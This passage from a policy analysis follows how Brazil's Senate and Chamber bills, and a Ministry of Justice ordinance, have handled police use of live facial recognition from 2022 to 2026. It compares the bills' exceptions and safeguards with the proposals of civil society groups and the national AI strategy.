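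Critics also object to the spending priorities and the choice of contractors. Nunes points to towns in Bahia that received the technology although fewer than 5% of homes had basic sanitation. Transparência Brasil reports that in Goiás, newly founded companies with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding.

### The missing law and the weak safeguards

The LGPD calls for a specific law on public security, but no such law exists, and Transparência Brasil concludes that police facial recognition is "precarious and illegitimate". It argues that the police are not completely exempt from the LGPD, because principles such as purpose and necessity still apply to policing, and says the ANPD took this view in a 2023 technical note. It adds that data protection is a constitutional right and that the state may owe compensation to people it wrongly arrests.

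A police force could reply that Congress exempted public security from most of the LGPD without prohibiting the processing of data, and that the constitution charges the police with preserving public order. This is a reasonable defence of searching for someone wanted under a warrant, but a much less convincing one for scanning millions of people with no rules on accuracy, storage or access. The question of legal authority is secondary for supporters of a ban such as Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which argues that the dangers would remain even with a law in force.

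The record supports the critics on safeguards, since outside oversight was still missing four years after the EBIA proposed it. A victim's public complaint, rather than an audit, prompted Sergipe's suspension, so it is not a counterexample.

### How far the cameras have spread

DPU and CESeC surveyed the states and the Federal District between July and December 2024. Rodrigues reports that Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe did not answer, so the spending total omits the state where two of the best-known wrongful stops took place. The study's count of 376 active projects and nearly 83 million people is also uncertain, because CESeC and DPU's slides on the same study list 337 projects and 81 million people, with no explanation for the difference.

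The counting rules matter more than that discrepancy. *Metodologia de monitoramento*, from CESeC's Projeto Panóptico, classes a project as active once it is out to tender, before any camera has scanned a face. The population figure includes every resident of a municipality where a system in a public place is in use or under test, so a city of one million with cameras at a single bus station adds one million people. Probably far fewer than 83 million Brazilians pass such a camera regularly.

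Even so, the number of projects has grown from the 195 that CESeC counted earlier. Between April 2025 and Nunes's count that September, it rose by about 18%, to 442, while the population covered rose by only about 5%, to 87 million. This suggests that most of the new projects were in small towns or in cities already on the list. No newer national count seems to have appeared in 2026, but state legislators remain interested. In April, Bocchini (2026) reported in *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* that a racial justice group had reviewed 183 AI proposals in five state assemblies and found far more emphasis on control and surveillance than on subjects such as education.

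### Banning or regulating

The disagreement is about whether safeguards could make live face matching acceptable. Supporters of regulation think the harm comes largely from bad software, secret contracts and careless officers, and that rules can change these. Supporters of a ban think the harm lies in the ability to identify anyone in a public place, and that rules written by one government will not bind the next.

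Some organisations have taken positions on both sides of this divide. The standard police reports that LAPIN planned for the EBIA left out wrong matches, but LAPIN later signed a letter demanding the rates of false positives. CESeC signed the same letter, yet its 2025 study with DPU recommends a national law, independent audits, limits on how long police keep biometric data, and a judge's permission before police use the results in investigations, according to Rodrigues. A few months later, Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies that a general prohibition was the most responsible course, but in the same presentation he listed the conditions that any exception should meet. Even the ban campaign ended its joint statement with Transparência Brasil by requesting "control mechanisms and limitations".

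A group can seek a ban on facial recognition cameras and support regulation as a fallback, because it can still prefer audited cameras to unaudited ones. The impact reports and error rates that regulators need would also be useful evidence for a ban. The risk for supporters of a ban is that a law with weak conditions would give the police the legal basis they now lack.

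## Biometric surveillance in Congress, 2022 to 2026

The Senate began work on a general AI bill in 2022, and the bill's rule on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by bodily features, usually by camera and without their cooperation, has loosened since. The bill as introduced would have made the police wait for a specific federal law before scanning crowds. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 lets them search a crowd for anyone with an open arrest warrant. A separate bill on facial recognition, which reached the Senate from the Chamber of Deputies in 2026, permits the technology by default instead of prohibiting it.

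### What the coalition asked of the jurists

In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to combine three AI bills into one. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. A different committee had drafted the "LGPD Penal" for the Chamber two years earlier.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), then a network of 51 organisations, sent the commission its proposals on 30 June. It argued that the law should ban AI uses whose risks are too hard to avoid, reduce or compensate for, and it listed five: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition, and social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personality. It also wanted the future regulator to be able to add to the list.

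The coalition objected that police facial recognition is inaccurate, more so for some racial groups, and that it can create a feedback loop. If the police stop more people in a black neighbourhood, they record more offences there, and a system that relies on those records sends them back to the same streets. This can happen even if the software never mistakes one face for another.

The submission makes a narrower case than the coalition's open letter for a ban, which objected to surveillance even by software without errors. A legislator who read only the submission could reasonably have answered that accuracy tests and cleaner data would solve much of the problem. The proposed ban on "facial recognition in public spaces" was not limited to the police, so it could have covered a private company's cameras in a railway station.

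For uses that stayed legal, the coalition wanted human rights impact assessments open to public scrutiny and a right to human review of automated decisions.

### The rule in the bill as introduced

The jurists did not adopt the ban. They wrote a restrictive permission, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced their draft in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. Article 15 dealt with the continuous use of remote biometric identification by the police in spaces open to the public. It allowed this only if three conditions held together:

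- a specific federal law provided for it;
- a judge had authorised it in connection with an "individualised" criminal prosecution;
- the purpose was to prosecute a crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, to find victims or missing people, or to respond to a crime in progress.

The specific law would also have to make the responsible official review a match before acting against the person.

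Article 15 would have imposed a moratorium on searches such as a city using cameras to look through a festival crowd for 1,000 people with open arrest warrants. These searches would have been illegal from the day the bill took effect until Congress passed a specific law allowing them.

Even after Congress passed such a law, the city would have needed a judge to approve the search separately, because an arrest warrant authorises the police to arrest one person, not to scan everybody else at a festival. Some of the 1,000 would have dropped off the list because their alleged offences were too minor. Others would have dropped off because they were wanted for unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can jail people without a criminal prosecution.

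Like the "LGPD Penal" draft, the article left unclear what counts as "continuous" or "individualised". It is also hard to see how a judge could authorise a search in advance for a crime already in progress.

Elsewhere the bill offered some protection against biased systems. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the official print, defines indirect discrimination as covering practices that disadvantage a specific group, unless they have a reasonable and legitimate aim. Cameras that wrongly flag black people more often could meet that definition even if nobody intended the disparity, though the police would surely argue that catching fugitives is a legitimate aim.

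Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (August 2023) supports regulation as a way to make AI useful to public administration, and the coalition did not oppose the bill as a whole. The note also warns that AI built without transparency and diversity would entrench discrimination.

### What the Senate changed

A temporary Senate committee rewrote the bill in 2024. Article 13 of the committee's preliminary text listed prohibited systems under the heading "excessive risk". In May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies proposed amendments on police facial recognition, on autonomous weapons rules that they called surprisingly permissive, and on a list of high-risk uses that restored only part of the original list.

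The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the committee had received almost 200 amendments and approved the text by a symbolic vote after a deal between the party blocs. Symbolic votes do not record individual positions, so the committee's vote does not show which senators favoured the biometric rule.

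The new rule looks stricter than the old one at first, because it begins with a prohibition. Article 13 forbids remote biometric identification "in real time" in spaces open to the public. It then makes four exceptions:

- **Criminal investigations and trials.** A judge must authorise the use beforehand and give reasons. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in an offence, the offence must not be a minor one, and the police must have no other way to obtain the evidence.
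- **Victims, missing people and serious threats.** The police may search for victims of crime or missing people, or act on a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
- **Crimes in progress.** The offence must carry a prison sentence of more than two years, and the police must inform a judge immediately afterwards.
- **Fugitives and warrants.** The police may recapture escaped defendants and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

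The exception for investigations sets strict conditions, similar to those for wiretaps, and would probably prevent the police from running a suspect's face through a city's live cameras just for convenience. The rule on crimes in progress also solves the timing problem in Article 15, because the judge learns of the search after it starts.

The exception for warrants matters most in practice because Brazilian cities mainly use the cameras to find people wanted on warrants. It makes legal the festival search that Article 15 would have stopped. The city needs no specific federal law and no judge's approval for the scan, and it can keep all 1,000 names on the list, including the child support debtors. Article 13 does not limit the number of cameras or how many days they run. The bill does require an official to review the match, and such uses must be proportionate and strictly necessary. A court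 could use the proportionality and necessity requirements to stop an extreme case, but a police force could start using its cameras before having to defend them as proportionate.

The change from "continuous" to "real time" also leaves searches of recorded footage outside the prohibition. The police could record the festival, search the footage the next morning, and still find out which stalls, meetings or protests a person had visited.

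### Why a prohibited use may have fewer safeguards

Critics also object to how the bill classifies facial recognition by risk. The bill prohibits excessive-risk systems and imposes duties, such as impact assessments, on high-risk ones. An excessive-risk system made legal by an exception may be subject to neither, because legislators do not normally write operating rules for systems they prohibit. A camera network that scans a million people could then face fewer requirements than a tool that ranks job applicants.

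Transparência Brasil calls this a "regulatory vacuum" and says the exceptions cover all current police uses of the technology in Brazil. Rodrigues reports that the 2025 study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC also found that the exceptions amount in practice to a broad authorisation.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces Article 5 of the Senate's text, which gives rights to people affected by any AI system "regardless of its degree of risk", so "vacuum" is somewhat too strong. They have a right to know that they are interacting with AI and a right to the correction of discriminatory bias. The bill calls for organisations to signal the use of AI with uniform icons or symbols. The only exception to the right to information is for cybersecurity and cyberdefence, so a city might well have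 to put up signs near its cameras.

The right to privacy in the same article offers less protection, because it refers to the LGPD, which mostly excludes public security. An individual right is also a poor substitute for an impact assessment, because it lets people complain after the police wrongly stop them, while an assessment could have exposed the problem before the cameras were installed.

### The argument in the Chamber

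On 7 August 2025 Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote to the Chamber's special committee on AI, offering briefings on the bill's rights and risk categories and asking for meetings later that month. The letter, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), doesn't discuss biometrics, but it lists the coalition's 53 member organisations, including all four non-profit members of the EBIA's public security subcommittee. The groups that had planned the strategy's safeguards were thus now lobbying together on the bill.

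Data Privacy Brasil sent the committee detailed amendments in September. Several could affect surveillance:

- The bill exempts systems that serve only national defence. Data Privacy Brasil wanted even these to respect due process and the bill's principles.
- The bill often mentions "vulnerable groups" without defining them. The proposed definition includes people who are at greater risk of harm from AI because of race, income or age.
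- Data Privacy Brasil wanted to stop sector authorities from setting their own procedures for algorithmic impact assessments. This could matter for policing if the sector authority were close to the police.

The exemption for defence has no counterpart for public security. In that respect the bill goes further than the LGPD.

Nunes spoke to the committee on 30 September. He preferred a general prohibition, but if the Chamber did not adopt one, he wanted each exception to require a specific law, which would restore the central condition of Article 15. He also asked for the duties that apply to high-risk systems, including continuous impact assessment, independent audits, human supervision and a way to contest results. He wanted public bodies to publish performance figures, and the data protection authority (ANPD), the National Council of Justice, police ombudsmen and human rights councils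 to take part in oversight.

His slides quote only two exceptions, in wording that differs from the Senate's, and he objects that "serious crime" is undefined. The Senate's text mostly avoids that problem by referring to the length of the criminal sentence or the class of offence. He is right that the text requires no specific law.

The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party, wanted looser rules. According to Transparência Brasil's statement of December 2025, he called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said limits on facial recognition would harm essential sectors such as public security.

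Ribeiro's description of the text is hard to reconcile with the critics' description. If the exceptions already cover everything the police do, the text restricts very little. His view makes more sense if he was thinking of future uses, or of the legal risk for a police force that must fit each search into an exception. For example, the Senate's text would usually stop the police from using facial recognition to look for a witness, or to follow a suspect live before they have enough evidence to satisfy a judge. People who fear constant tracking have most reason to oppose these uses, so loosening the rule to allow them would be a substantial change rather than a technical correction.

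The coalition and the ban campaign asked Ribeiro to reconsider. They also wanted a regulatory impact assessment, independent studies and a public consultation before any public policy based on facial recognition. By the end of 2025, the Chamber had not settled the biometric rule.

### The Ministry of Justice's interim rule

In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice had already issued Ordinance 961/2025, which covers the use of information technology, including AI, in criminal investigation and public security intelligence. The ordinance broadly follows the Senate's approach to live biometric identification, a general ban with exceptions. It applies to federal forces, and to state and local bodies when they use money from the national public security and prison funds.

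The ordinance attaches rules on the technology to federal funding, which the ministry's 2019 offer of money for cameras did not do. But a state that pays for its own cameras can avoid the rules, and a later minister can revoke the ordinance without Congress's approval.

### A separate bill on facial recognition

Rodrigo Gambale, a federal deputy from São Paulo, introduced Bill 1828/2023 after proposing a similar bill as a state deputy in 2019. The state bill originally required facial recognition cameras in São Paulo's metro and suburban train stations. After the state assembly passed it, LAPIN's *Nota Técnica PL 865/2019* (2021), written with the digital rights group Access Now and ITS Rio, asked for a full veto on the grounds that the bill was unconstitutional and had received very little public discussion. The governor vetoed it.

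The federal bill went to the Chamber's floor in July 2026 in a new version by its rapporteur, Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), this version would permit facial recognition in bus, railway and metro stations, on platforms, inside carriages, in public streets, and in public offices and buildings. It would also allow public bodies and transport companies to sign agreements to modernise and connect their systems.

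The draft permits this only if users ensure transparency, data security and respect for fundamental rights, and only with human intervention. It also forbids "massive surveillance".

The draft's ban on massive surveillance could restrict the police a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how the term is interpreted. If it covers scanning every metro passenger to find one fugitive, the draft bans a practice that it also permits in stations. A judge would probably avoid that contradiction by interpreting the term more narrowly, to mean something like storing everybody's movements or following people who are on no list. The festival search for 1,000 people with warrants would then be legal. The ban would be much easier to enforce if the definition were based on how long the police keep the faces of people who do not match.

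Whether human intervention prevents harm also depends on how and when it happens. An officer who acts on an alert by stopping someone in the street, and only then checks their documents, has intervened, but the harm has already begun.

The clearest rule covers searches for missing people. A relative or a competent authority must formally request the search, which must have a time limit and be auditable. These conditions are sensible, but the Chamber's description oddly attaches them only to missing people. The case for time limits and audits is stronger in a search for a murderer, where a wrong match can bring armed officers, than in a search for a lost child, where it may cause embarrassment.

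The Chamber then sent the bill to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026), it was awaiting dispatch, the step at which the Senate decides where a bill goes next. The deputies may have changed the July draft before sending it. The official summary covers facial recognition and "other automated means" of biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services. This scope goes beyond policing and could include a hospital or a water company.

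If Congress passes both bills, courts may have to reconcile them. Bill 2338/2023, the general AI bill, begins with a prohibition, while the July draft of Bill 1828/2023 begins with a list of permitted places. Courts often prefer the more specific law, here Bill 1828/2023, which would help the police. Congress could avoid the problem by stating in Bill 1828/2023 that the limits in the general AI law still apply.

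### The EBIA's safeguards in the new texts

The bills contain counterparts to several of the EBIA's six actions, but many of these may not apply to police cameras. The table's entry for Bill 1828/2023 is based on the Chamber's description of the July 2026 draft.

| EBIA action | Bill 2338/2023 as the Senate passed it | Bill 1828/2023, July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision (68) | A national system of AI regulators, with doubts about its reach over the exceptions | Audits for missing-person searches |
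| Impact reports (69) | Compulsory for high-risk systems, but not clearly for the exceptions | None described |
| Means of response (70) | Rights to information and correction of bias | Human intervention, without a described complaints procedure |
| Published results (71) | No specific duty to publish police figures | A general duty of transparency |
| Data protection law for policing (72) | Not supplied, and no longer a condition of use | Covers some uses of biometrics, not police data in general |
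| Sandbox (73) | General provisions for AI | None described |

People's rights would gain the most legal force, since the EBIA only proposed that monitored people should have effective means of response. The Senate moved backwards on the data protection law. Article 15 would have given police forces a strong reason to want that law by barring them from using live cameras without it. The Senate's exceptions remove that incentive.

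These similarities do not show that the strategy influenced the bills. When the coalition recommended impact assessments to the jurists in 2022, it cited the constitution's environmental rules, the law on regulatory agencies and the LGPD as Brazilian precedents. For several of its proposed bans, it cited the European Commission's draft AI law. The jurists' Article 15 is closest in wording to the "LGPD Penal" draft, which the science ministry had left out of the EBIA.

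Neither bill appears to require the police to publish how many people they stop by mistake or to test a system's error rate by race before using it. Nunes's request for published performance figures would come closest to filling that gap if the figures included wrong matches as well as arrests.
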